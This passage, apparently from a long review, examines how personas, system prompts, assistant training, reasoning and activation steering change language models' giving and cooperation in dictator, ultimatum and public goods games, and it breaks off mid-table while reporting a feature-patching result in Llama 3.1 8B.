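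Most of the models tended to split evenly whatever the system prompt, and only Mixtral's behavior changed much from one short prompt to another. The word "helpful" in the prompt therefore doesn't seem to cause the giving, although assistant training could make a model accommodating even without that word.

The long prompts had larger effects. DeepSeek's system prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models noticeably more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's had no significant effect. Einwiller and colleagues also list Llama among the models that system prompts did not significantly affect, which seems to contradict the results for DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts. A study that runs a model through a commercial product may therefore measure the effect of the product's instructions as well as the model's own behavior.

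Some models were also sensitive to details of the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave very different amounts depending on the phrasing, became more generous as the sum grew, and gave away far more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". A fairness rule can't explain the last difference, because the two words mean the same thing. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved from an even split under any variation.

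When models did not give half, they mostly gave more, and Grok, Gemini and Llama frequently gave away most of the money. Gifts of more than half fit the helpful default better than the learned norm. However, each model converted its own free-text answer into an amount kept and an amount given, so some of these gifts may be mix-ups between the two, as may Llama 3.3's offers of the whole sum.

Neutral rewordings also help show whether a persona has an effect beyond that of changing the wording. Suppose ten rewordings of the same question produce average gifts between $42 and $50. If adding "you are a 55-year-old nurse" then lowers the average gift from $48 to $44, the change is no larger than ordinary rewording might cause. Ma's study partly avoids this problem by averaging over thousands of prompts with random characters, but a study that compares one persona prompt with one plain prompt does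 not.

Einwiller and colleagues also used the free-text answers to study how models present their choices. They counted words that signal a justification, such as "because" and "therefore", and words that signal how sure the speaker is, such as "definitely" and "I think". DeepSeek used more of both when it split evenly, and a wider variety of justification words, while GPT-4.1 mini gave little justification. They take DeepSeek's language as a sign of deeper reasoning, but it may only show that DeepSeek writes longer defences of the conventional answer. Ma's word counts also suggest caution, because words related to compassion and empathy often accompanied smaller gifts, and the pattern differed from model to model.

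### Dark traits in the ultimatum game

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 small open-weight models one of five levels of the Dark Factor. This is psychologists' term for what narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits have in common, a readiness to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. At level 1 the prompt said "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain", and at level 5 "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests".

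The proposer had €40 and could offer either €20 or €8. The responder always faced the €8 offer. With roughly 170,000 decisions in each role, the results were:

| Assigned level | Proposers who offered half | Responders who accepted €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

(The acceptance rate at level 2 follows from the overall average of 80%.) Human proposers with higher scores on a Dark Factor questionnaire also made fewer even offers, but the drop was smaller, from 90% to 34%. The comparison with human responders is harder to use because Ferraz and colleagues describe people with darker traits inconsistently, as more willing to accept unfair offers in the paper's introduction but much less willing in its results.

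Models offered half only 49% of the time overall, compared with 81% for people, but these figures don't support Ferraz and colleagues' suggestion that the models are more selfish at baseline. The 49% is an average over the five levels, so it depends on how often the experimenters assigned each one. They assigned all five equally often, whereas ruthless people are a small minority of the human sample. If they had used only levels 1 and 2, the models would have offered half 84% of the time, slightly more often than people.

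The responders' choices barely followed the assigned trait, but their written reasons did. Ferraz and colleagues found that, in both roles, the models mentioned fairness and cooperation less, and gain and high payoffs more, at each higher level of the trait. They conclude that the prompts changed the responders' reasoning without changing their behaviour.

A simpler reading is that both characters have a reason to accept. For a ruthless responder, €8 is better than nothing, and for a cooperative one who "rarely" harms others, rejecting would cost the proposer €32. Only a responder who thinks fairness requires punishment would refuse, and none of the five descriptions mentions punishment.

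A second set of prompts supports this reading. The fair-minded responder is now described as feeling compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost, and the selfish one is told that "€8 is better than €0". Ferraz and colleagues tested five models with these prompts, and the correlation between the assigned level and acceptance rose from −0.29 to 0.46. The responders could follow their character once the prompt explained what that character would do. Acceptance rates also moved further from the human rates in all five models.

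Wang and colleagues found that invented characters changed the responder's answer more easily than any other answer. This can be consistent with the flat acceptance rates because their responders named a minimum acceptable offer, which can rise from 1% to 15% of the sum without changing whether the responder accepts an offer of 20%.

Newer models' offers changed even more abruptly between trait levels. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 offered half every time at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5. Level 3 describes a person who balances their own interests with those of others, which does not really rule out an even offer. GPT-5.1 also accepted the €8 at every level.

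### Intermediate traits and induced sadness

Most people are neither saintly nor ruthless, so Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, looked for a way to produce intermediate characters without writing a new prompt for each. Their method uses two opposite descriptions, A and B, and combines the scores that the model gives each possible next piece of text under them:

combined score = A + λ(A − B)

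At λ = 0, only description A counts, and at λ = −1 only description B does. Suppose that A describes an honest, modest person and B a greedy one, and that "50" and "0" are the only possible gifts. If "50" scores 3 and "0" scores 1 under A, and the scores are reversed under B, the combinations are:

| λ | Score of "50" | Score of "0" | Chance of giving $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 99.8% |
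| 0 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 12% |

Values above 0 exaggerate A, and values below −1 exaggerate B.

Yeh and colleagues had a model divide $100 worth of rewards with a coworker while they varied three traits from a standard personality inventory. The amount given rose with the level of honesty-humility (a correlation of 0.74) and agreeableness (0.49), but not emotionality (−0.03). The three traits rank in the same order in human studies.

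The result is less informative about intermediate characters. Yeh and colleagues used values of λ from −30 to 30 in steps of ten, and only λ = 0 falls in the range from −1 to 0. The other values exaggerate one description or the other, so the correlations mostly show whether each trait raises or lowers the gift.

The order of the traits may also reflect how directly each description relates to money. The honesty-humility prompt includes the sentence "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain" and describes somebody with no interest in a lavish lifestyle. The low end of agreeableness includes a short temper, which has less to do with dividing rewards. The definition of honesty-humility in people also includes fairness and a lack of greed, so the parallel with people doesn't rule out this explanation.

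*Sparks of Rationality* reports that Qwen3 4B gave more as a dictator after researchers induced sadness, even though sadness does not directly imply an amount to give. People also give more when sad in some studies. Induced sadness and disgust also made the model reject more unfair ultimatum offers.

The researchers induced emotions either by describing them in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. Across the study's tasks, descriptions in the prompt usually had larger effects, which were often more extreme than in people. The models' written reasoning suggests this happened because they treated the emotion as a premise and worked out what it implied, along the lines of "because I feel X, I choose Y". In an illustration about gambling, the model reasons that the user wants it to show fear, so it should avoid the gamble. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants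 guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. A model trained on text saying that sad people give more could raise its gift in the same way.

### Describing a trait and acting on it

The strongest evidence that personas can be superficial comes from outside the money games. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared what 18 models reported about themselves with how 12 of them behaved. The models filled in questionnaires on self-control and the Big Five traits, which include agreeableness and neuroticism. Assistant training made their self-descriptions more agreeable, more open, less neurotic and more consistent from one run to the next.

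The 12 aligned models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one, they chose how many cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion and could change their answer. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, 82% matched the human direction for Qwen3 235B and 68% for GPT-4o, though only Qwen3's result was clearly better than chance.

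Han and colleagues next assigned personas. One described an agreeable character, which in people goes with yielding to others' opinions, and the other described a self-controlled character, which goes with taking fewer risks. For each, they used three established ways of writing persona prompts and asked how well a model's answers revealed whether it had received the persona. The coefficients below are for an increase of one standard deviation in the questionnaire score or the behaviour:

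| Persona | Questionnaire score for the same trait | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (yielding to the user) |
| Self-controlled | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (taking risks) |

These coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds. Han and colleagues report a coefficient of 3.95 for one of the agreeable prompts, so a model scoring one standard deviation higher on agreeableness has about 52 times the odds of having received the persona. The matching coefficient for yielding to the user is 0.03, which raises the odds by only 3%. One of the three agreeable prompts had a small but significant effect on yielding. None of the self-control prompts significantly affected risk-taking.

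These results may not apply to dictator games, because *The Personality Illusion* includes no task in which a model divides money. It also leaves out reasoning models, whose written reasoning might connect an assigned trait to a choice more reliably. The results do undermine the common shortcut of checking that a persona worked by asking the model to describe itself.

### Why "generous" changes the gift

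Personas change gifts a lot, even though they barely change behaviour in these tasks. One possible explanation is that the trait word nearly describes the gift itself, since "generous" means giving a lot. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares a "generous" with a "selfish" decision maker who must reply with a single number, the amount given away. A personality questionnaire is similar, because an item about being kind almost repeats the description of an agreeable person. In the card task, by contrast, the model has to work out how many cards a self-controlled person would turn over.

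This explanation also fits the ultimatum game. "Ruthless" suggests the €8 offer but not whether a responder would accept or reject, and acceptance followed the trait only after the prompt stated the connection. The explanation fits Ma's results too, since being 43 or married doesn't suggest a particular amount. It fits induced sadness less well, unless the model learned the finding about sad people in training.

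Researchers could test this explanation by changing the prompts. Phelps and Russell's "ruthless equities trader" also "prioritizes personal gain", and a researcher could keep only the occupation. A researcher could also ask how much the dictator keeps instead of how much they give. A model that follows the meaning of "generous" should then answer with a low number, while one that merely associates the word with large numbers would answer with a higher one.

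A large persona effect shows that a model can play both selfishly and generously, roughly as such people do, and that its usual gift is not a fixed limit. It can't show why the model gives that amount when the prompt assigns no persona. A model that has learned a norm could set it aside to play a selfish person, and a model that tends to accommodate the user would also keep the money, because the user asked it to be selfish.

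A prompt that assigns no character doesn't produce a neutral player either. Phelps and Russell argue that a chatbot has no intrinsic character, and that the helpful assistant is one of many characters a prompt can create. Einwiller and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant remains when the system prompt is empty, at least in models trained as assistants. A model's default is therefore best estimated by the range of its gifts across many neutral wordings that assign no character. By that standard, Claude 3 Haiku clearly gives half by default, while Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly has a default.

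## What training and reasoning do to generosity

The learned-norm hypothesis attributes a model's default gift to training on human text, while the helpful-default hypothesis attributes it to assistant training. The most direct test would be to have the same model play before and after assistant training. Researchers have done this only in part, so we must also rely on less direct evidence.

### Where the two hypotheses disagree

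| Observation | Learned norm predicts | Helpful default predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model compared with its aligned version | the base model already favours even splits | generosity appears or grows with assistant training |
| Gifts above half | rare | possible, since a larger gift pleases more |
| The user owns the money | advice matches the model's own play | advice favours the user |
| The other player was kind or unkind | the kind player gets more | both get about the same |
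| The model's own verdict | the gift is the one it rates highest | the gift may exceed it |

Several common findings, such as a gift of exactly $50 every time, fit both columns. The predictions in the table are also less definite than they look. For example, a model might have learned the norm that an adviser should be loyal to the client, and its advice would then favour the user because of that norm.

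Gifts above half are the most useful test in the dictator game, because Fehr and Schmidt's formula rules them out. Once the gift g exceeds 50, the dictator is behind by 2g − 100, and the utility is

U = (100 − g) − α(2g − 100) = 100(1 + α) − (1 + 2α)g

Each further dollar the dictator gives lowers U by 1 + 2α. The loss is only the dollar itself when α = 0, and twice that when α = 0.5. U would rise only if α were below −0.5, which describes a player who enjoys having less than the other player.

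A player who cares more about the recipient than about itself could give more than half. Suppose that extra dollars matter less the more a person has, and that the dictator maximises

(1 − a) ln(100 − g) + a ln g

where a is the weight on the recipient. The best gift is then 100a dollars. A gift of $70 implies a weight of 0.7, so this dictator cares more than twice as much about the recipient as about itself. That would be odd in a person facing a stranger, but less odd in a system that its developer has trained to put other people's wishes first.

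An ultimatum proposer who offers more than half may simply be afraid of rejection. The same fear can explain even splits, as an experiment by Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, makes it possible to check. GPT-4o could split 100 points evenly or propose a split that favoured itself. The responder could turn down only the unequal split, which left both players with 10 points. GPT-4o chose the even split 96% of the time, compared with 51% for people. It also stated how often it expected others to accept the unequal split, so one can work out what that split was worth to it:

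| Proposer's share in the unequal split | Acceptance that GPT-4o expected | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72% | 46.0 |
| 65 | 71% | 49.1 |
| 70 | 69% | 51.4 |
| 75 | 66% | 52.9 |
| 80 | 61% | 52.7 |
| 85 | 36% | 37.0 |

The even split earns the proposer 50 points. By GPT-4o's estimates, a completely selfish proposer would also split evenly in three of the six games, and would gain less than 3 points from a different split in the others. GPT-4o therefore gives up almost nothing by proposing fair splits. As a responder, it accepted nearly every offer of 20 points or more, so it expected other players to be much harder to satisfy than it was.

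Lu and colleagues also fitted an extended version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to all of GPT-4o's choices. They estimate α, the penalty for having less than the other player, at 0.035 and β, the penalty for having more, at 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people. GPT-4o's penalty for having more is thus about 17 times its penalty for having less. Its $50 gifts and $1 minimum in other experiments implied the same imbalance.

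### Base models and their aligned versions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is the largest comparison of base and aligned models. The researchers tested 120 pairs, each a base model and an aligned model from the same developer, to see which one better predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. Each model read the rules and the history up to a decision but did not play, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, they counted this as a two-thirds chance of acceptance. They then correlated these chances with what people did.

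In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decided whether to believe a seller's claims about quality, and in the negotiation game the players haggled over a price. The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, each over ten rounds. Shapira and colleagues dropped pairs that rarely gave a usable answer or predicted badly, then counted which member of each remaining pair did better:

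| Human decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The ranking reverses in the last two rows, where there is no history. It also reverses within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, the aligned model was better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32, but from the second round on, the base model was better in 82 pairs and the aligned model in 4.

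The prompt format doesn't explain the base models' lead. They still won about five times as often as the aligned models when both received plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the aligned models had learned. Telling the models to play a fair-minded or a selfish person also made little difference. The lead grew with model size.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models predict what people approve of rather than what people do. People in repeated games retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and human raters are unlikely to reward a chatbot for doing the same. Aligned models predict better than unaligned ones in one-shot games, so alignment does not make their predictions worse in every setting.

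"Normative" has two meanings in the paper, however. In the introduction it means cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but in the analysis of one-shot games it means close to the Nash equilibrium. The aligned models' predictions correlated with that equilibrium at 0.41, and the base models' at 0.28. The two meanings may coincide in many matrix games, but they are opposites in the dictator game, where the equilibrium is to give nothing and the approved choice is to share. The aligned models' higher correlation is therefore evidence of textbook knowledge, not of a fairness norm.

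The study also can't show how much either kind of model would give. A model that correctly predicts a person will keep the money might still give away half of its own. The people in these experiments played against language models, mostly without knowing it. They chose from two or three options, so none picked an amount to give.

*Coopshift* (2026) comes closer to the ideal comparison because its models make the choices themselves. It follows seven model lineages through three stages: the base model, training on example answers, and preference or reinforcement training. It measures the change within each lineage before averaging, so differences in the original training text largely cancel out. One of its games is a trust game with an investor and two trustees, who state what they intend to return.

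*Coopshift* states its main result in its subtitle: later training amplifies a "memory curse" in cooperation, which presumably means that models cooperate less when they can see more of the past. If so, a simple tendency to be helpful doesn't explain the result, since an obliging assistant should keep cooperating whatever has happened. But the investor only chooses whether to invest, so the game can't be used to measure gifts above half. The last stage of training also differs between model families. For DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, reinforcement training probably had little to do with pleasing users.

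Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative American sample and to several models, which Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. In these, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

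In the other 13 dilemmas, omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, was stronger in the models than in people. In a second experiment, most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their decision.

Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of these two biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the chat version had both biases, while the base model and Centaur, the version trained on human choices, had neither. Assistant training therefore seems to have caused the biases, while training on human choices did not. Dolan suggests that training for helpfulness could explain the models' altruism, which is plausible, but this comparison did not test it.

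The two biases suggest that chat training can instil habits that have little to do with pleasing people. An agreeable assistant should lean towards "yes", and an omission bias should make a model less generous in a dictator game, where doing nothing usually means keeping the money.

### How feedback can select a norm

The learned norm and the helpful default can both be partly right, because feedback training works on what the base model has already learned. Shapira and colleagues cite a standard result about this kind of training. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives answer x before training and r(x) is how highly raters score that answer, the ideal result of training is

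new p(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x)/c)

where c controls how close the model must stay to its original behaviour. Training multiplies the probability of answers that raters like and shrinks the rest.

Suppose that a base model's gifts vary much as people's do, and that c is 1. One group of raters scores gifts of $0, $25, $50 and $100 at 0, 2, 4 and 2, so it likes the even split best. Another scores them at 0, 2, 4 and 6, so it prefers larger gifts throughout. These invented numbers give:

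| Gift | Before training | Raters like the even split best | Raters like larger gifts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 2% | 1% |
| $25 | 20% | 6% | 5% |
| $50 | 38% | 91% | 68% |
| $100 | 2% | 1% | 26% |

After feedback from the first group of raters, the model gives half almost every time. The even split was already common in the training text, but feedback made it the default. One could call this a learned norm, because the rule came from human writing, or an effect of assistant training, because the model hardly varied its answer after the feedback. After feedback from the second group, hyper-fair gifts, those of more than half, rise from 2% to 26%, which fits the description of the helpful default.

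The example also shows why testing a base model would not fully settle the question. A base model that gives half in 38% of its answers already has the norm but doesn't apply it reliably. Researchers would need to compare the whole distribution of gifts at each stage of training. If assistant training mainly concentrates answers at half, it has selected an existing norm, but if it mainly moves them above half, it has added generosity beyond that norm.

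### Developers that train for different habits

All the major developers train on large amounts of human text and want a helpful assistant, yet their models differ widely in how much they cooperate, so neither fact is enough to explain generosity. Affonso found that cooperation in ten games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and sharing a common resource, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, although all 25 models were about equally good at coordinating with a partner and at reasoning several steps ahead.

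The four larger Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend holds for every new model, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7%. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to the developers' alignment procedures. That seems likely, but the developers also use different training text, and the study can't separate the two effects.

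How the models responded to their partners is more relevant to the two hypotheses than how often they cooperated:

| Model | Cooperates after the partner cooperated | Cooperates after the partner defected | Cooperates in the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

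Opus almost never cooperated with defectors, so it doesn't seem to give way out of habit. It behaves more like a player with a norm of returning what it receives. In the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate, Opus mostly kept cooperating, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 stopped, which suggests that their earlier cooperation was strategic. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game.

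Lu and colleagues found the same selectivity in GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. In one version, a second mover facing a defector could give up 5 points to raise the defector's payoff from 15 to 90. GPT-4o did this 2% of the time, compared with 10% for people. If GPT-4o simply liked to oblige, it could have done so here at very little loss to itself. When the first mover had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated in 90% of cases, although this meant giving up 45 points.

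Not every model is so selective. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which neither hypothesis predicts.

Part of the gap between Anthropic's models comes from the design of Affonso's study. The larger ones played only against fixed strategies, usually once per game, while the smaller ones also played against other models. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the earlier rounds, but Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 50%. Haiku cooperates 68.5% of the time after cooperation and 5.1% after defection. With partners like those of Opus, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time instead of 37%, which closes nearly half of the gap between them. (Some partners copy the last move they saw, so Opus also earned part of its partners' cooperation.)

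### Training a model to be selfish or moral

Lu and colleagues also changed a model's preferences by training two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. In the "rational" version's examples, the player maximises its own expected payoff. In the "moral" version's examples, the player gives half the weight to the Kantian question of how well it would do if everyone acted as it does.

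In one example for the rational version, mutual cooperation pays 81 each, mutual defection pays 38 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 34. The second mover should defect even if the first mover cooperates, because 90 is more than 81. The first mover should assume that 28% of people return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection. Cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 and defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7, so a selfish first mover cooperates.

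Lu and colleagues then tested both versions on the prisoner's dilemma and on simplified trust and ultimatum games that had not been part of the training. The figures are percentages:

| | People | GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Invests as trustor | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Shares the proceeds as trustee | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
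| Proposes an even split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

The rational version learned to defect every time as second mover, but its self-interest carried over only partly to the other games. As trustee, it still shared with the trustor in 55% of cases, though a selfish player would keep everything. As responder, it always refused an offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10. It seems to have learned a rule narrower than self-interest, perhaps to cooperate when it moves first and be tougher when it moves second. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that it always cooperated as first mover because they had selected many training examples in which that was the best choice.

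Its even splits in the ultimatum game are less puzzling, because there a model trained to be selfish would earn the most by making the same offer as a fair one. It predicted that responders would accept an unequal split at most half of the time, so proposing one would have earned it no more than about 39 points on average, compared with 50 for the even split.

GPT-4o remained highly cooperative whether the prompt described it as self-interested or as moral. Training on only 400 examples was therefore more effective than instructions. Later training can override the default, but we can't infer from this whether the default came from human text or from assistant training.

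Even without such training, the smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in these games, except that they accepted unequal offers as responders. Lu and colleagues point out that OpenAI had optimised both models for science, mathematics and coding, so training unrelated to generosity may still reduce it.

### Reasoning models give less, but not nothing

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers in six games, with 100 trials each. Its title comes from a 2012 study by Rand and colleagues, which found that people who decided quickly were more likely to cooperate. Psychologists still dispute what that result means.

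In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could give 100 points to a partner, who received double. In the public goods game, four players could each contribute 100 points to a pot that was doubled and split equally. A player who contributed had a net loss of 50 points, while the other three gained 50 each. In the ultimatum game, the model named the lowest offer it would accept. In the fifth game, it could give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who had failed to share. In the sixth, it could do the same to a player who had taken points from somebody else.

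Each cell shows the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second. The dictator and ultimatum rows are shares of the 100 points, and the other rows are percentages of trials:

| | GPT-4o, o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-V3, R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift as dictator | 49.6, 42.0 | 47.3, 29.7 | 48.8, 27.6 | 41.0, 32.1 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 95, 16 | 96, 3 | 3, 0 | 100, 96 |
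| Contributes to the public good | 96, 20 | 100, 2 | 23, 0 | 99, 93 |
| Minimum acceptable offer | 10.0, 6.8 | 9.2, 7.6 | 10.0, 21.9 | rises |
| Punishes a partner who did not share | 13, 4 | 100, 74 | 90, 79 | falls |
| Punishes on behalf of somebody else | 98, 59 | 100, 81 | 95, 100 | rises |

All four reasoning models gave less as dictators, but in different ways. o1 gave nothing in 16 of its 100 trials, and its average and reported spread are what one would get if it followed the usual rule of giving exactly half in the other 84. "Greed" is a strong word for R1's behavior, because it gave close to 28% almost every time, which is also the human average in Engel's meta-analysis.

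Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason. In the public goods game, it contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but 33% of the time when it first wrote out 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again lowered contributions by 57.7%.

These prompts may have changed more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in the example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to consider uncertainty "and ensure self-interest", which in effect gave the model a goal. The request to reflect may also change the answer, because a model trained to be accommodating may take it as a hint that its first answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3, which usually refused to contribute, could be used to test this. If it contributed more when asked to reflect, the request itself would be changing the answer, and reasoning would not necessarily make models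 more selfish.

In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but it also contributed more than it did in all-o1 groups, while GPT-4o contributed less and less. Both were adjusting to the other players, which a model following a fixed selfish rule would not do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, and concludes that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation.

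The punishment games are the clearest evidence that plain selfishness does not explain the results. The smallest offer R1 would accept was 21.9%, more than twice V3's minimum, and R1 punished on behalf of somebody else in every trial. A selfish player would do neither. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the minimums imply an α of about 0.39 for R1 and 0.125 for V3. R1 was less generous than V3 but less tolerant of being treated unfairly, and both changes brought it closer to human players.

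Reasoning is also hard to isolate as the cause. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each pair share most of their training, but o1 came out months after GPT-4o and may differ from it in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the cleanest comparison, because extended thinking can be switched on or off in the same model. Turning it on lowered Claude's gift in the dictator game by 9 points but barely affected its cooperation.

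Affonso's results don't show a general decline in cooperation either. Across the ten cooperation games, R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6% vs. 31.0%). Turning on thinking changed the rate by only 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by less than 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of these games lasted ten rounds, so a player who thinks ahead has a reason to cooperate, since the partner can respond. Players in Li and Shirado's one-shot games don't have that reason.

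Li and Shirado attribute the spontaneous giving to feedback training, which they think favours cooperative answers out of the wide variety in human text. This explanation combines the two hypotheses described above. They attribute the calculated greed to reasoning techniques that researchers developed partly for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This second explanation is more speculative. The dictator game is the only one of the games in which a player always loses exactly as many points as the other gains, so a poker player's outlook should have reduced giving in that game to almost nothing. But o1 gave half in most trials, and its cooperation collapsed in the two games where everyone could have gained.

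A simpler explanation is that reasoning models treat a game as a problem to solve. The well-known textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game is to defect. The textbook answer to the dictator game is to give nothing, but this is so trivial that models may take the question to be about fairness. *Sparks of Rationality* also suggests that reasoning can raise giving when the prompt supplies a reason to give. Inducing sadness made reasoning models consistently give more as dictators, but had weaker and less consistent effects on models answering without reasoning.

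## Internal features that raise or lower giving

To find which part of a model's internal activity produces its answers, researchers can change that activity in an open-weight model as it answers and see whether it gives a different amount. The answers alone can't show this. Several groups have raised or lowered giving this way without changing the prompt, but it is less clear what they changed in the model.

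### How to read and change a model's activity

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that several of these studies use, processes text through 32 layers. Each layer updates the hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers for every piece of text. The last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines how likely each possible answer is.

In activation steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the hidden state while the model answers:

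h′ = h + αf

Here h is the original hidden state, f is the steering vector and α sets the strength. To find f, researchers usually run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one trait and subtract one set's average hidden state from the other's. If f points from selfish to generous, a positive α should raise the gift and a negative α should lower it.

Hidden states are hard to interpret directly because the same numbers carry many signals at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as equal shares. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns that the dictionary is not guaranteed to be complete, so a model may rely on something missing from it.

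Activation patching tests whether a feature affects the model's answer. Researchers run the model on two matched prompts, record the feature's activity in one run and copy that value into the other. Suppose a feature for equal shares has an activity of 3 when the prompt contains the word "generous" and 1 when it contains "selfish" instead. Researchers run the "generous" prompt again with the feature held at 1. If the model gives less, the feature contributes to its giving.

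### "Generous" and "selfish" in one small model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used all three tools on the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model it was a "decision maker", a "generous decision maker" or a "selfish decision maker" and asked it to divide $100. They read the probabilities of the ten most likely next pieces of text and averaged the valid amounts, rather than collecting repeated answers. The average gift was 46.4% with no trait word, 49.1% with "generous" and 22.1% with "selfish".

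The model gave 27 points more when the prompt called it "generous" than when it called it "selfish", and about 24 of those points lie between "selfish" and the default. The contrast therefore mostly captures what makes this model less generous than usual. Even when called generous, the model gave no more than about half on average, which fits a learned norm of equal division better than a habit of pleasing the other player.

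To find the features behind the contrast, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the hidden state moved along each feature's direction when "selfish" became "generous". They repeated this with eight variations of the prompt, which changed the sum, the wording or the trait words (to "prosocial" or "egoistic", for example). They kept the features that moved the same way every time and chose the 2,048 strongest as candidates. The dictionary has 262,144 features per layer, and the candidates make up about 0.02% of the total across all layers. They are most common around layer 20.

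They then checked which of the candidates were also active on six standard benchmarks, with 30 questions from each. Three benchmarks require deliberate reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. The others call for quicker associations, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Each feature received the score

D = (deliberate − quick) / (deliberate + quick)

where the terms count the questions on which the feature was active. A feature active on 12 deliberate questions and 4 quick ones scores 8/16, or 0.5. After dropping features that were rarely active, Zhang and colleagues called the top third "System 2" features and the bottom third "System 1" features, after psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking.

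Under the "generous" prompt, they set each group to its values from the "selfish" prompt:

| Features changed | Fall in the average gift |
|---|---|
| 328 features tied to deliberate tasks | 10.3 points |
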